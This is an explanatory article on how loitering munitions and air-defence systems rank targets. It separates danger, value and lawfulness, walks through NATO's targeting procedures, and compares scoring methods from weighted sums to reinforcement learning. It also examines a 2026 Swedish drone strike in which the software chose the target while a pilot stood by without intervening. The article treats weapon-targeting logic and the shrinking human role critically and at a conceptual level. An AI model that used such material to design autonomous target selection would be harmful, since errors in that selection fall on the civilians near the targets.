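# How loitering munitions rank targets by threat, and how much human judgement remains

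## What does it mean for a weapon to rank its targets?

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target and explodes. Engineers developed the first ones in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars, whose crews switch them on only briefly. Later models were built to attack tanks, artillery and people, and the smallest now fit in a backpack. In most of them, a human operator watches video from the drone's camera and chooses the target. Some can now detect several objects, rank them by priority, which is called target prioritisation, and attack the first without a person choosing it. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person.

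A loitering munition has a built-in warhead and seldom comes back, unlike a reusable armed drone, which releases a bomb or missile and flies home. Operators can recover some models that find nothing to attack. A loitering munition differs from a guided missile mainly in how long it can fly. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton compares two weapons built to destroy air-defence sites. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and has a range of about 55 miles, while the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles.

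Ranking matters because a loitering munition can circle for hours. In that time it may come across objects that nobody knew about at launch, and it may have several in view but only one warhead. Someone who fires a missile with a four-minute flight, by contrast, usually has a particular target in mind already.

Atherton likens radar-hunting loitering munitions to mines in the air, because they react to whatever matches the characteristics their sensors can detect. The comparison fits a weapon that meets one radar, but not one that meets two. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) observes that mines react to a stimulus and make no comparative choice. Selection in the ordinary sense requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer some and set others aside.

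### From detection to attack

A loitering munition might be circling above a road at the edge of a village, with five vehicles in view. A tank is driving towards the operator's infantry. A mobile air-defence launcher stands beside a wood. An armoured bridge-layer, an engineering vehicle that carries a folding bridge, is parked behind a barn with its engine cold. An ambulance is waiting at the crossroads, and a farmer is towing a trailer across a field.

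The first step is detection, in which the software separates five objects from the background of road, trees and roofs. Classification sorts them into broad kinds, such as tracked vehicle, truck or tractor. Identification is harder because it has to establish the specific type of vehicle and which side it belongs to, and opposing armies sometimes use the same tank. For both classification and identification, the weapon compares its sensor data with target profiles, which are stored descriptions of the kinds of target it may attack. If all goes well, the ambulance and the tractor match no profile and drop out. Prioritisation then ranks the tank, the launcher and the bridge-layer, and the weapon attacks the one ranked first. Target selection is the whole process of narrowing five candidates to one. Careful procedure adds positive identification, a last check just before the attack that the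 object in view is the intended lawful target.

Errors in one step carry over to the next. If the software classifies a tractor as a launcher, it gives the tractor a launcher's rank, and the ranking step has no way to detect the error.

Even an accurate ranking is limited because it always puts something first. If the tank and the launcher drive off, the bridge-layer moves to the top without having changed. If only the misclassified tractor is left, it becomes the best target available. The ranking doesn't determine whether the weapon should attack anything at all. That decision has to come from a person or from a rule a person wrote beforehand.

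### Danger, value and lawfulness

People often call such a ranking a "threat assessment", a term that conflates how dangerous the object is, how much destroying it would help the attacker, and whether the attacker may lawfully strike it.

Threat evaluation, in the strict sense, estimates only how dangerous each detected object is to something the force wants to protect, and may express the result as a number, the threat score. The estimate means little until someone has specified what needs protecting. The launcher beside the wood, for example, poses little danger to the infantry down the road but a great deal to a helicopter flying to them. Target value is what the attacker gains by destroying the object, whether or not it threatens anyone now. Lawfulness depends on the law of armed conflict, which permits attacks only on military objectives, and forbids even those if the expected civilian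 harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

For the five vehicles the answers come apart:

| Vehicle | Danger now | Value of destroying it | Lawful to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank driving at the infantry | High, to the infantry | High | Yes, unless the expected civilian harm is excessive |
| Air-defence launcher | High to aircraft, slight to infantry | High, especially before an air operation | Yes, on the same condition |
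| Parked bridge-layer | None | Possibly the highest, if the enemy must cross a river tomorrow | Yes, on the same condition |
| Ambulance | None | Some, since wounded soldiers would return to duty more slowly | No, while it does medical work |
| Tractor | None | None | No |

A weapon that ranked by danger would put the bridge-layer last of the three military vehicles, but a staff officer thinking about the river might put it first. Both orderings are reasonable, because the weapon is ranking by danger and the officer by military value. Ranking by value alone would be a problem in the case of the ambulance, because the system would count it as worth attacking.

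The danger a target poses and the legal protection of the people in it can change while the object stays the same. If a tank's crew climb out with their hands up, the danger has gone and the law now protects them, but the vehicle is as valuable as before.

NATO's manual on choosing targets, *AJP-3.9* (November 2021 edition), separates value from danger in some definitions but combines them in another. It defines a high-value target as one that is critical to an actor for achieving its goal. A high pay-off target is a high-value target whose loss would bring NATO's side a disproportionate advantage. Both definitions are based on value, to the actor in the first and to NATO in the second, rather than on danger. A time-sensitive target, however, is one that needs an immediate response because it either poses a danger to friendly forces, now or soon, or is a "highly lucrative" and fleeting opportunity.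 An object's rank on a list of urgent targets therefore doesn't show whether it was included because it is dangerous or because it is valuable.

NATO states that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack; a legal assessment has to come first. In its examples, an empty hospital that the enemy uses as a command post may become open to attack, but the same building keeps its protection if staff still treat patients there. The two could look identical from the air, so a profile that describes shape, heat or radio emissions may identify an object without showing how people are using it.

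The three questions have the same answer when a warship defends itself against a missile. A missile flying at the ship is dangerous, worth destroying and lawful to shoot down, so a threat score can answer all three. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships, detects, evaluates and fires at incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes existing use as directed against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent, and often under human supervision. The paper also warns that these limits are loosening. Over a road at the edge of a village, a high threat score does not show that a target is worth destroying or lawful to attack.

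### How people do the ranking

NATO's joint targeting cycle, which serves land, sea and air forces together, is a useful comparison because it also narrows down possible targets, but spreads the work over many people and several lists. It has six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff then develop possible targets, and specialists work out which lawful means could produce the intended effect on each. The commander approves an order of priority, units plan and carry out the attacks, and staff assess the results, which feed into the next round.

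Nations or commands put objects forward for the candidate target list, which holds those not yet validated. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the commander or a delegate, validates them. It checks whether attacking the object would serve the commander's objectives, whether international law and the rules of engagement allow it, and whether the sources behind the nomination are credible. Valid targets go on the joint target list. Some are lawful to attack but only under conditions, such as at certain times, and these go on a restricted list. Protected objects go on the no-strike list. Subordinate commands nominate targets from the valid ones, and the commander approves the joint prioritised target list, which amounts to a formal order to attack. Each command then receives its share of the targets.

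Sari describes the cycle as a series of filters. The outermost is political approval of whole classes of target, followed by military usefulness, the quality of the intelligence, the law and the practical means of attack. Staff may give some objects more attention than others from an early stage, but an object is ranked in the final order only after a board has examined it and found it valid. Positive identification comes after the ranking, when the crew or operator about to attack confirms that the object is the one on the list.

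The bridge-layer could go through all this if intelligence analysts had noticed it behind the barn some days ago, but the tank could not. For targets that appear suddenly, or that nobody located in time, NATO has a shorter procedure called dynamic targeting, which compresses the checks but keeps them. It normally deals with the current 24 hours. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. "Fix" means working out what the object is and where it is. While tracking, staff also watch the movements of civilians nearby. At the "target" step, they must satisfy the rules of engagement and the limits on collateral damage (unintended harm to people and property) and get final approval.

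Much of the speed comes from deciding priorities in advance. NATO publishes a sample matrix for time-sensitive targets that is about as close as public doctrine gets to a written threat ranking. A high-threat surface-to-air missile system comes first, to be attacked with any available asset if it "poses or soon will pose" a threat to planned air missions. Two kinds of loaded missile launcher follow, if NATO's forces or key infrastructure are within their range. National leaders who pose a threat come fourth and do not displace the priority targets already planned. Each row also sets who may approve the attack, which rules of engagement apply, how much collateral damage the commander will accept and what standard of identification the attack requires. A lower-ranked target can need more senior approval. A subordinate commander may approve an attack on the surface-to-air missile system, but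 an attack on a national leader needs approval from NATO's supreme commander in Europe. NATO also advises commanders to limit the number of categories, or the priorities may become meaningless.

The ranking in that matrix depends on phrases such as "soon will pose", which a person has to interpret at the time. Software that did the ranking would need a computable substitute for each phrase.

NATO excludes close combat from these procedures, and it uses a separate term, combat engagement, for action so immediate that neither the full cycle nor the short one is feasible. A platoon that launches a backpack-sized loitering munition at a tank a few hundred metres away may well be in that category. For such users, the realistic comparison is with a soldier's quick judgement under fire rather than a board's decision.

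### Which steps a small weapon could take over

Sari describes three possibilities. At one extreme, the weapon would run the whole process alone, from discovering targets to validating them. He considers this unrealistic at present because even headquarters, which have far more computing power and time, have automated only separate tasks. A small aircraft would also need access to wider intelligence and the ability to judge how reliable a source is. At the other extreme, a person has already chosen a particular target and the weapon only steers to it, so it selects nothing.

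In intermediate cases, people choose an area and a category of target, such as a type of enemy vehicle. The weapon searches the area, compares each object it detects with a profile of that category, and attacks a match. The Harpy does this by checking radar emissions against a stored library of hostile signals. If several objects match, the weapon may also have to prioritise among them. This is the limited case in which a loitering munition would rank targets by itself.

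For such a weapon, a match serves as both validation and approval. In NATO's full cycle a board examines the individual object, but here people have examined only a category, and nobody has looked at the particular tank, the road it is on or the farmer 80 metres away. Sari finds the weapon's work closer to dynamic targeting than to the full cycle, which seems right for finding, fixing and tracking but less so for the "target" step. Limits on civilian harm must be built into the choice of area, hours and category before launch or applied by the weapon through its own sensors. Otherwise they are not applied at all. Lawyers dispute whether an operator can complete the legal duty to verify a target before launch.

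### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon or its software proposes a target, and a person must approve it before the weapon attacks. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it in time. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, or nobody is expected to. If an operator fails to respond because they are distracted or have lost track of the situation, the attack does not happen in the first arrangement but goes ahead in the second.

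Atherton cites a definition from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* in which loitering munitions search, decide and attack with no human able to intervene. That definition fits the Harpy but not the many models that an operator steers by video, so you can't tell what role a person plays from the type of weapon alone.

The person's position in the loop can also change in mid-flight. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper that distinguishes between the military uses of artificial intelligence, discusses "last mile targeting", in which software takes over when a weapon with limited autonomy loses its connection to the operator. A soldier may launch the weapon intending to approve the target, then find the radio link jammed. Atherton notes that requiring a person's approval makes these weapons less effective under jamming, the conditions where they would be most useful. This is a military argument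 for moving the person out of the loop.

An operator may decide whether to attack without having any part in the ranking. If the software sorts the vehicles and displays only the first, the operator can approve or refuse an attack on the tank but may never learn that the launcher was there. Sari remarks that some automated tools already reduce the human decision to confirmation.

Much of that automation is in decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to people but does not apply force itself. According to press reports that Sari cites, Israel's Habsora system compares several sources of intelligence, checking for instance that a suspect telephone is at a given address, and suggests targets to analysts. Diplomats long concentrated on autonomous weapons. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the discussion has widened since 2023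 to other military uses of AI. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) compares the two technologies across the phases of the targeting cycle and examines how each affects the human role.

According to the ICRC, a decision-support system may feed information to a weapon, but the result is not an autonomous weapon system if a human makes the decision. The same ranking software could be used in either kind of system. If it lists the tank, the launcher and the bridge-layer on a soldier's tablet and waits for the soldier to decide, it is decision support. If the same list goes straight to the munition's steering, the software is part of a weapon, and the legal rules on weapons apply to it.

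## How is a threat score computed?

The method comes from air defence, where several aircraft or missiles may approach at once and the defenders cannot shoot at every one immediately. *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms* (Johansson and Falkman, 2008) bases the threat score on a target's inferred capability and intent to damage what the defenders are protecting. This is called a defended asset, and it may be an airfield, a power station or a ship.

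People assessed threats before computers did. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes Britain's early radar network, in which servicewomen moved markers across a large map as reports came in. Commanders used the map to decide which fighters to send against which bombers. Software does the same job faster and gives each target a numerical score.

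Each score measures the threat one aircraft poses to one asset, so "threat" has a fairly clear meaning here. According to *Threat evaluation in air defense systems using analytic network process*, a bomber is a larger threat to ground units than a fighter. A warship mostly protects itself, so there is only one asset to consider. Roux and van Vuuren (2007) note in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* that navies often run such systems fully automatically. On land, where assets may be far apart and differ in importance, the software advises an operator.

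Once targets have been scored, a separate calculation, called weapon assignment, matches weapons to targets, allowing for range, ammunition and reloading time. The simplest method gives the highest-scoring target the best available weapon, then works down the list. A more demanding method searches for the best overall plan across all targets and weapons, even if that delays firing at the most dangerous aircraft by a few seconds.

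### Capability, intent and opportunity

Capability is an object's ability to do damage. Defenders estimate it from the type of aircraft, the weapons it probably carries and the number of aircraft flying with it. Intent is the will to do damage, which no sensor can measure. Roux and van Vuuren list signs from which it can be inferred: the aircraft's speed, height and heading relative to the asset, whether it has switched on the radar that aims its weapons, whether its movements resemble a known form of attack, and whether it seems to be avoiding detection.

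Opportunity is whether the object is in a position to act. A hostile bomber 1,000 km away has capability and intent, but it can do nothing for the next hour. The usual signs are the aircraft's distance from the asset, the time it would need to get there, and how close its present course will bring it. *An ontological analysis of threat and vulnerability* (2006) treats opportunity as an element of threat alongside capability and intent. The vocabulary isn't settled. Many papers use "proximity" for much the same thing, while *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) uses "opportunity" for capability and intent combined.

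The signs of capability and intent also overlap. Naeem and colleagues list speed as evidence of both. A system that scores the two separately and adds the scores will count a fast aircraft's speed twice unless its designers correct for this.

Intent is the hardest of the three to estimate. Roux and van Vuuren write that the evidence may be scattered over a wide area and a long time, that it comes in many forms and can be relevant in unexpected ways, and that there are no good models of what an individual pilot is thinking. An airliner landing at a civil airport beside an air base looks like an attacker if judged only by its movement, because it flies towards the base, loses height and gets closer.

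Most researchers seem to have responded by leaving intent out, at least under that name. *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* (Taşdemir and Atan, 2026) counted the criteria used in 56 studies of threat assessment. Distance from the air-defence system appeared in 49 studies, speed in 48, altitude in 38 and intent in eight. The count somewhat understates the role of intent, since direction of flight, which is partly a sign of intent, appeared in 29 studies, but these systems still mainly measure motion.

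*The origin of threat assessment* (Greenhough, 2016) discusses an old adage in the defence sector that threat equals capability times intent. If either factor is zero, the threat is zero. A friendly bomber has great capability but no hostile intent, so it poses no threat. If a system adds the two factors instead, the bomber still scores points for its capability, so an earlier step has to remove friendly aircraft. Roux and van Vuuren assume that another system has already classified the aircraft, and their method ranks only those classified as hostile, near hostile or unknown.

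### Lists and weighted sums

The oldest way to turn observed signs into a ranking is a fixed priority list. Someone decides in advance that ballistic missiles come before bombers and bombers before reconnaissance aircraft, and the software sorts what it detects in that order. NATO's matrix for urgent targets is such a list with conditions attached. A rule can also sort by a single measurement, such as distance. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) lists "closest first" among the rules commonly used in real systems.

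A priority list has the considerable advantage that anyone can read it and predict what the weapon will do. But a list can't weigh one consideration against another. If bombers always come before drones, a bomber 150 km away outranks a drone that will hit the fuel depot in 20 seconds.

A weighted sum allows such trades. The designers choose several features, convert each to a number between 0 and 1, and give each a weight for its importance. The score is then

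S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and the weights usually add up to 1. The object with the highest S goes to the top.

Suppose two drones are approaching a power station. Drone A is close and carries a small charge, so it scores 0.9 for closeness and 0.3 for the damage it could do. Drone B is farther away and carries a large charge, so it scores 0.4 for closeness and 0.9 for damage. If each feature has a weight of 0.5, A gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 and B gets 0.65, so the defenders shoot at B first. If closeness has a weight of 0.7 and damage 0.3, A gets 0.72 and B gets 0.55, so they shoot at A first.

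The sensor data was the same both times, and the order changed because somebody changed the weights. Both settings are defensible. A commander with one slow gun might reasonably worry more about the drone that arrives first, while one with several fast guns might worry more about the drone that could destroy the turbine hall. The order switches when closeness has a weight of about 0.55. If one designer picked 0.5 because it looked neutral and another picked 0.6 because closeness seemed slightly more important, their systems would rank these two drones differently.

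Converting measurements to the 0-to-1 scale also involves a choice, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the closeness scores came from a scale that runs from 1 at zero distance to 0 at 10 km, which puts drone A 1 km away and drone B 6 km away. If the designers stretch the scale to 20 km, A's closeness score rises to 0.95 and B's to 0.70, which narrows the gap between them.

| Weights (closeness, damage) | Scale for closeness | Drone A | Drone B | First |
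|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 10 km | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 10 km | 0.72 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 20 km | 0.755 | 0.76 | B |

The weights in the last row still heavily favour closeness, but B ranks first again by a negligible margin. A reviewer could not tell why from the weights alone.

Published weights sometimes have little evidence behind them. Taşdemir and Atan give distance a weight of 0.133 and intent a weight of 0.022. They calculated these by dividing the number of studies that used each criterion by the total number of uses (49 and 8 out of 368). The weights therefore measure each criterion's popularity with researchers, which may depend more on how easily a radar can supply it than on how well it predicts an attack.

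### Asking the experts

Experts can also supply the weights. In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, experts compare every pair of criteria. For example, they state whether speed matters more than altitude and by how much, usually on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (overwhelmingly more). A calculation turns their answers into weights. The experts can then compare the candidates in the same way, one criterion at a time. The method also checks the answers for consistency. An expert who considers speed twice as important as altitude, and altitude three times as important as range, should rate speed about six times as important as range.

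Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. The University of Idaho's *Analytic hierarchy process* explains that the method helps people find the decision that best suits their goal rather than prescribing a "correct" one.

In a fuzzy rule system, experts write rules such as "if the aircraft is close, fast and very lethal, the threat is high", and the software treats words like "close" as matters of degree. An aircraft 40 km away might count as 70% "close" and 30% "medium". Several rules then apply partially, and the software combines their results into one threat score. Operators can read the rules, but the number of rules grows quickly with each added feature. Six features with three levels each give 729 possible combinations.

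Sahni and Das (2026) combine the two approaches in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*. Their simulated defenders protect a runway and aircraft shelters in an area 200 km square against fighters, bombers, missiles, a drone and a surveillance aircraft, all approaching from different directions. The system scores nine types of target on range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, lethality and intent. It compares each type with two hypothetical targets, a positive ideal and a negative ideal. The final score is the type's distance from the negative ideal divided by the sum of its distances from both ideals, so it falls between 0 and 1.

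The results sit oddly beside the sample fuzzy rules from which Sahni and Das generated their data:

| Target type | Threat under the sample fuzzy rules | Final score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical ballistic missile | Medium | 0.6167 | 1 |
| Bomber | High | 0.4055 | 2 |
| Cruise missile | Medium | 0.4027 | 3 |
| Group of fighters | High | 0.4004 | 4 |
| Group of bombers | High | 0.3971 | 5 |
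| Other | Low | 0.3787 | 6 |
| Electronic-attack aircraft | Medium | 0.3620 | 7 |
| Fighter | High | 0.3217 | 8 |
| Airborne surveillance aircraft | Low | 0.3091 | 9 |

The ballistic missile ranks first by a clear margin, which seems sensible. Less than 0.01 separates second place from fifth, so a small change in the weights could reorder those four. The single fighter's rank is harder to explain, because it falls below the miscellaneous "other", which is rated a low threat. Under the rules, the fighter is close, fast, very lethal and about to strike, and its threat is rated high.

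Sahni and Das report that their method "performs satisfactorily" against a baseline of the fuzzy system alone on a separate set of test data, but they give no accuracy figures. In simulation, the system ranked fast, lethal aircraft nearby above slower missiles far away, and it ranked even a cargo aircraft highly if the aircraft was very close and meant to attack. These rankings are what one would expect from the rules, so they show that the software works as intended, but not that this order would save more of the airfield than another.

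Intent has a weight of 0.0085 in the ranking, under 1% of the total. The expert judgements that Sahni and Das print make intent three times as important as range, but the ranking weights make range about 24 times as important as intent. Sahni and Das estimated those weights from data that the fuzzy system produced, and they don't reconcile them with the experts' judgements. Malik and Das (2014) presented a paper with the same title and identical result tables at a conference twelve years earlier, before cheap attack drones became common.

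Experts may disagree about which targets to engage first. Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target in order of engagement, found large differences, and combined the rankings using averages and medians. An average can give a target a position that no expert chose. If half the experts put small drones first and half put them last, the average puts drones in the middle.

Another difficulty is rank reversal, which *Prioritizing project risks using AHP* lists among the main issues with the hierarchy process. Adding or removing one candidate can change the order of the others, even if they haven't changed. This is more likely to matter in air defence than in a comparison of five projects, because the set of candidates changes whenever an aircraft appears, turns away or crashes. Two bombers could swap places because a third left the area.

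These methods also tend to produce precise numbers from patchy information. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report from Australia's defence research organisation, DST Group, favours a probabilistic method for naval use because it can represent uncertainty and ignorance about the situation. However, the mathematics is considerably more complex.

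### Learning the order

A machine-learning program can learn to imitate existing threat scores, or it can try attacking targets in different orders in a simulation and learn from the resulting damage.

Taşdemir and Atan did the first. They collected 223 target situations from published studies and described each by 26 criteria. Only 1,552 of the resulting 5,798 values were available, so they estimated the rest, nearly three-quarters, from similar cases. For each target, they combined the original study's score with their own weighted sum, and they trained a neural network to reproduce this combined score. On test data, the network's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the combined scores.

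The network's scores agree closely with the formula and the earlier studies, but the network could also be reproducing any errors in them. Nobody checked whether the aircraft with the highest scores went on to do the most damage. In the paper's demonstration with five aircraft, the entry for intent is blank for all five, and the software estimated the missing values before scoring the aircraft.

Palmas took the second approach, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns from numerical rewards and penalties. In his simulation, four weapons defend three zones against 50 attack drones. The weapons need time to turn and recharge, so they cannot stop every drone. The sensors also make mistakes, correctly recognising a medium-sized explosive charge only 40% of the time. At each step, the program chooses one drone for each weapon to target. The penalty for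 each drone that gets through is the drone's explosive power multiplied by the value of the zone it hits.

Palmas compared the learned policy with random choice, which did worst, and with a handwritten rule that combined each drone's explosive power, its distance from the zones and the zones' importance. Over 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 40.70% with the learned policy and 52.14% with the handwritten rule, or about 22% less with the learned policy. With the learned policy, the weapons also spent more of their time locked on to a target (66.81% against 53.29%) and made better use of their shots (63.29% against 54.99%).

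This is better evidence than agreement with earlier scores because it measures what got through. It is less clear how much of the gain came from judging threats better. The handwritten rule uses each drone's current position and ignores its speed and heading, while the learned policy receives several successive positions, which can indicate where a drone is going. The policy also receives each weapon's direction, so some of its advantage may come from choosing drones that a weapon can reach without a long turn. That is sensible, but it isn't threat evaluation. Palmas mentions but didn't test another common rule, which estimates the expected loss from a drone's distance to impact and the value of the zone, and which would have been harder to beat.

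The simulated attackers were also fairly easy to defend against, since they followed precomputed paths and did not react to the defence. Palmas leaves decoys, stealthy drones and field trials to future work. He presents the program as decision support that would give human operators a ranked list to approve or change.

A learned policy still depends on arbitrary weights. Palmas gave the three zones values of 2, 5 and 10, so the program learned to treat a hit on the third as five times as bad as the same hit on the first. With other values, it would have learned to protect different things. An outsider can find and dispute the weights in a weighted sum, but their influence is harder to trace in a trained network, where it is spread through thousands of numbers. Palmas lists better ways of explaining the program's decisions as future work.

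The simulation also has no friendly aircraft, airliners or birds, so every object is an attacker. The program cannot leave a weapon idle while any attackers remain. That is a reasonable simplification for a study of defence against a swarm, but it means the training does not teach the policy when to hold fire.

### When the weapon is the attacker

A loitering munition over enemy territory usually has no airfield or power station to protect. Much of the arithmetic above is meaningless without a defended place, because it uses the target's heading relative to that place and its time to impact there.

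An operator could sometimes give the weapon something to protect, such as a platoon. If its software has the platoon's position, it can score a tank driving at the platoon much as an air-defence system scores a bomber. But the scores would depend on an up-to-date position, which a weapon under jamming may not have.

More often, the ranking reflects target value, which people set before launch. For example, they may rank air-defence launchers above tanks and tanks above trucks, and the weapon applies that list to whatever it finds. People also set the priorities for a Swedish demonstration in 2026. A fixed list is the oldest and simplest form of ranking. It is easy to inspect, but it doesn't respond to what the objects are doing, whereas a score based on danger would change as a tank approached infantry.

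Some features would even change meaning. In air defence, a close object is urgent because it will soon do harm. For an attacking weapon, closeness mainly reflects the weapon's own opportunity to strike, because it can reach a close target quickly and the target has less time to hide. If designers reused the air-defence formula without removing closeness, it would give higher threat scores to targets that are merely easier to hit.

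The effect of uncertainty should also reverse between air defence and attack. Taşdemir and Atan deliberately raise the threat score of an aircraft about which little is known, so that the defenders don't overlook it. That is prudent when something unidentified is flying at an air base. Over a village, an unidentified object may well be a farmer's tractor, so uncertainty should count against attacking it.

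Intent is already the weakest part of air-defence scores, and it is even harder to infer for ground vehicles. An aircraft flying low and fast at a military base has few innocent explanations, but a truck on a road has dozens, and a parked vehicle gives no sign of intent at all. Firing reveals a vehicle's intent, and an air-defence radar that is switched on is at least known to be working, which helps explain why radars were the first targets for these weapons. For most other vehicles, the software has to rely on the type of object, so the score depends almost entirely on recognising that type correctly. Air-defence systems can at least check a doubtful identification against behaviour.

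The same problem would arise in choosing the reward for a learned policy. Palmas could express his goal as damage to three zones. For an attacking weapon, someone would have to decide how many points a launcher is worth compared with a tank, and how many the weapon should lose for hitting an ambulance. If they left ambulances out of the reward, hitting one would not lower the weapon's score.

Ranking errors also matter more for a munition with one warhead than for an air-defence battery. A battery that ranks two bombers in the wrong order may still have time to shoot at both, but the munition can attack only the target ranked first.

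Outsiders mostly don't know which of these methods a particular loitering munition uses. Roux and van Vuuren wrote in 2007 that developers typically keep the inner workings of air-defence systems secret, and makers of loitering munitions publish little about their ranking rules. A claim that a weapon "prioritises targets" could refer to a list of three vehicle types or to a policy learned from millions of simulated attacks, and outsiders can't tell which or check the weights.

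## What did the Swedish demonstration of 2026 show?

Scaleout Systems, a software company in Uppsala, is a partial exception to this secrecy. In January 2026, a drone running its software flew over a snow-covered test range at Karlskoga in Sweden. It found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. Scaleout has since outlined how its software ranks targets, but has not published the formula or the weights.

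The flight was part of Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA), a programme led by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. According to TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, the concept was first shown publicly that month at Winter Demo 2026.

The story resurfaced in September 2026, under headlines such as TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. NATO's role was smaller than that headline suggests. Scaleout (2024) announced that DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, had selected it for a reconnaissance project called FEDAIR. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) dates the selection to February 2025. The project received 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone*. No public account shows that NATO paid for the strike or ordered the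 weapon.

Tom's Hardware credits the original report to Ars Technica, another technology news site, and describes a demonstration video by Scaleout, so much of the coverage seems to come from one article and the company itself. TechRadar notes that BAE's release about Winter Demo does not mention the strike. The release describes a three-day event for about 20 start-ups and technology companies, with the Swedish defence minister on a panel.

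### Five minutes over the range

Tom's Hardware reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds and finished the whole mission in under 320. That left at most about two minutes to fly to the vehicle and attack. If the ranking was final only when the search ended, the pilot had no longer than that to review the target choice and object to it. Neither company has said whether the pilot could see the ranked list or only the video.

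According to Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the software recognises objects in the camera image, estimates where each one is on the ground, scores them and passes the highest-scoring one to the steering. If the target disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking. When it detects the target again with enough confidence, it closes in.

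That last detection is the step closest to positive identification, and the software performs it alone. Scaleout does not describe a separate check that the object is the same vehicle as before, or that attacking it is still lawful.

The weapon attacked by dropping an explosive, as a reusable drone does, although the press calls it a loitering munition. The companies may have used a substitute aircraft to try out the software. If so, the flight tested the search and target selection more than the munition itself.

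### What people decided

People made most of the decisions before take-off. They set the mission and its parameters, and someone pressed a button to start it. According to TechRadar's headline, the drone also relied on a "human-drawn map", presumably of the search area, but the article mentions only parameters. People had also decided which kinds of vehicle the software should recognise and what to put on the range.

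The accounts are less clear about who decided that an engineering vehicle should come first. TecnoAndroid writes that the drone gave priority to the highest-value target foreseen by the mission, which implies that people had set the order. Tom's Hardware is more specific, writing that the mission flew under human-set parameters "to engage an armored engineering vehicle". If people had named that type in advance, the software only had to recognise it, and "picked its own target" overstates what it did. If they had set weights for several criteria and left the result open, the software had more influence on the choice.

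Either way, people chose the category of target and the software selected the object, which is the intermediate case Sari describes. If only one engineering vehicle was on the range, choosing the category was almost the same as choosing the object, but on a real road with six of them, the software would select which one.

The drone was an autonomous weapon system because its pilot was on the loop rather than in it. TechRadar reports that it had a continuous connection throughout the exercise, while Tom's Hardware reports that it completed the mission without needing communication. Both can be true if the link was working and nobody used it. But completing a mission without using the link doesn't show that the drone can work under jamming, which may also disrupt satellite navigation. In June, Scaleout deliberately cut a connection in a test with the Swedish Air Force that involved no weapon.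 One of the ground computers used in the test kept analysing images after it lost contact with the rest of the network.

### Threat or value?

Reports of the flight describe targets in terms of both threat and value. TechRadar writes that the drone identified "potential threats" and ranked the engineering vehicle as the "most valuable". TecnoAndroid likewise says it located threats and then gave priority to the target of highest value. These descriptions are compatible if "threat" is loose military usage for any enemy object and value determined the order.

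The result fits that reading. Armoured engineering vehicles clear obstacles, dig and lay bridges, so they tend to rank higher by value than by danger, like the bridge-layer behind the barn. But the evidence is weak, because the companies have not named the other objects on the range. If those were unarmed lorries, the engineering vehicle could have ranked first by either measure.

Scaleout's own description is better evidence. The software uses a weighted scoring formula, a method that air-defence systems also use, with "mission-configurable criteria", so people can change the priorities for each mission. Scaleout mentions that detected objects may differ in class, in how often the drone has seen them and in the software's confidence about them. *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, the company's home page, adds "real-time environmental data" without explaining the phrase. Neither page mentions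 anything that the drone was protecting, which a threat score in the strict sense requires. The software therefore most likely ranked objects by preset value, perhaps adjusted for how well the drone could see each one.

If sightings and confidence add to the score, a missile launcher glimpsed once through fog might rank below an engineering vehicle in plain view, even if the commander wanted the launcher more. Such caution is partly desirable, but in a weighted sum a high value can also make up for low confidence. Preventing that requires a separate threshold that excludes doubtful objects. Scaleout describes one for resuming the pursuit of a lost target, but not for entering the ranking.

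The software also updates the ranking continuously during the flight, so a higher-priority object that comes into view can replace the current target without any action by the operator. An operator who has judged the first target acceptable may be supervising an attack on a different one a few seconds later.

### One test or two?

In its technical description, published on 16 February 2026, Scaleout wrote that it had tested the system in an "arctic strike demonstration". Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate test from the January strike and at one point calls it "the February test". Scaleout's post gives no date for the flight, so February may only be the month of publication.

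| | January strike, in press reports | "Arctic" test, in Scaleout's post |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Karlskoga | Karlskoga |
| Conditions | Snow | Snow, heavy fog, −18 °C |
| Target types | Armoured engineering vehicle; others not named | Missile launcher, command vehicle, radar vehicle |
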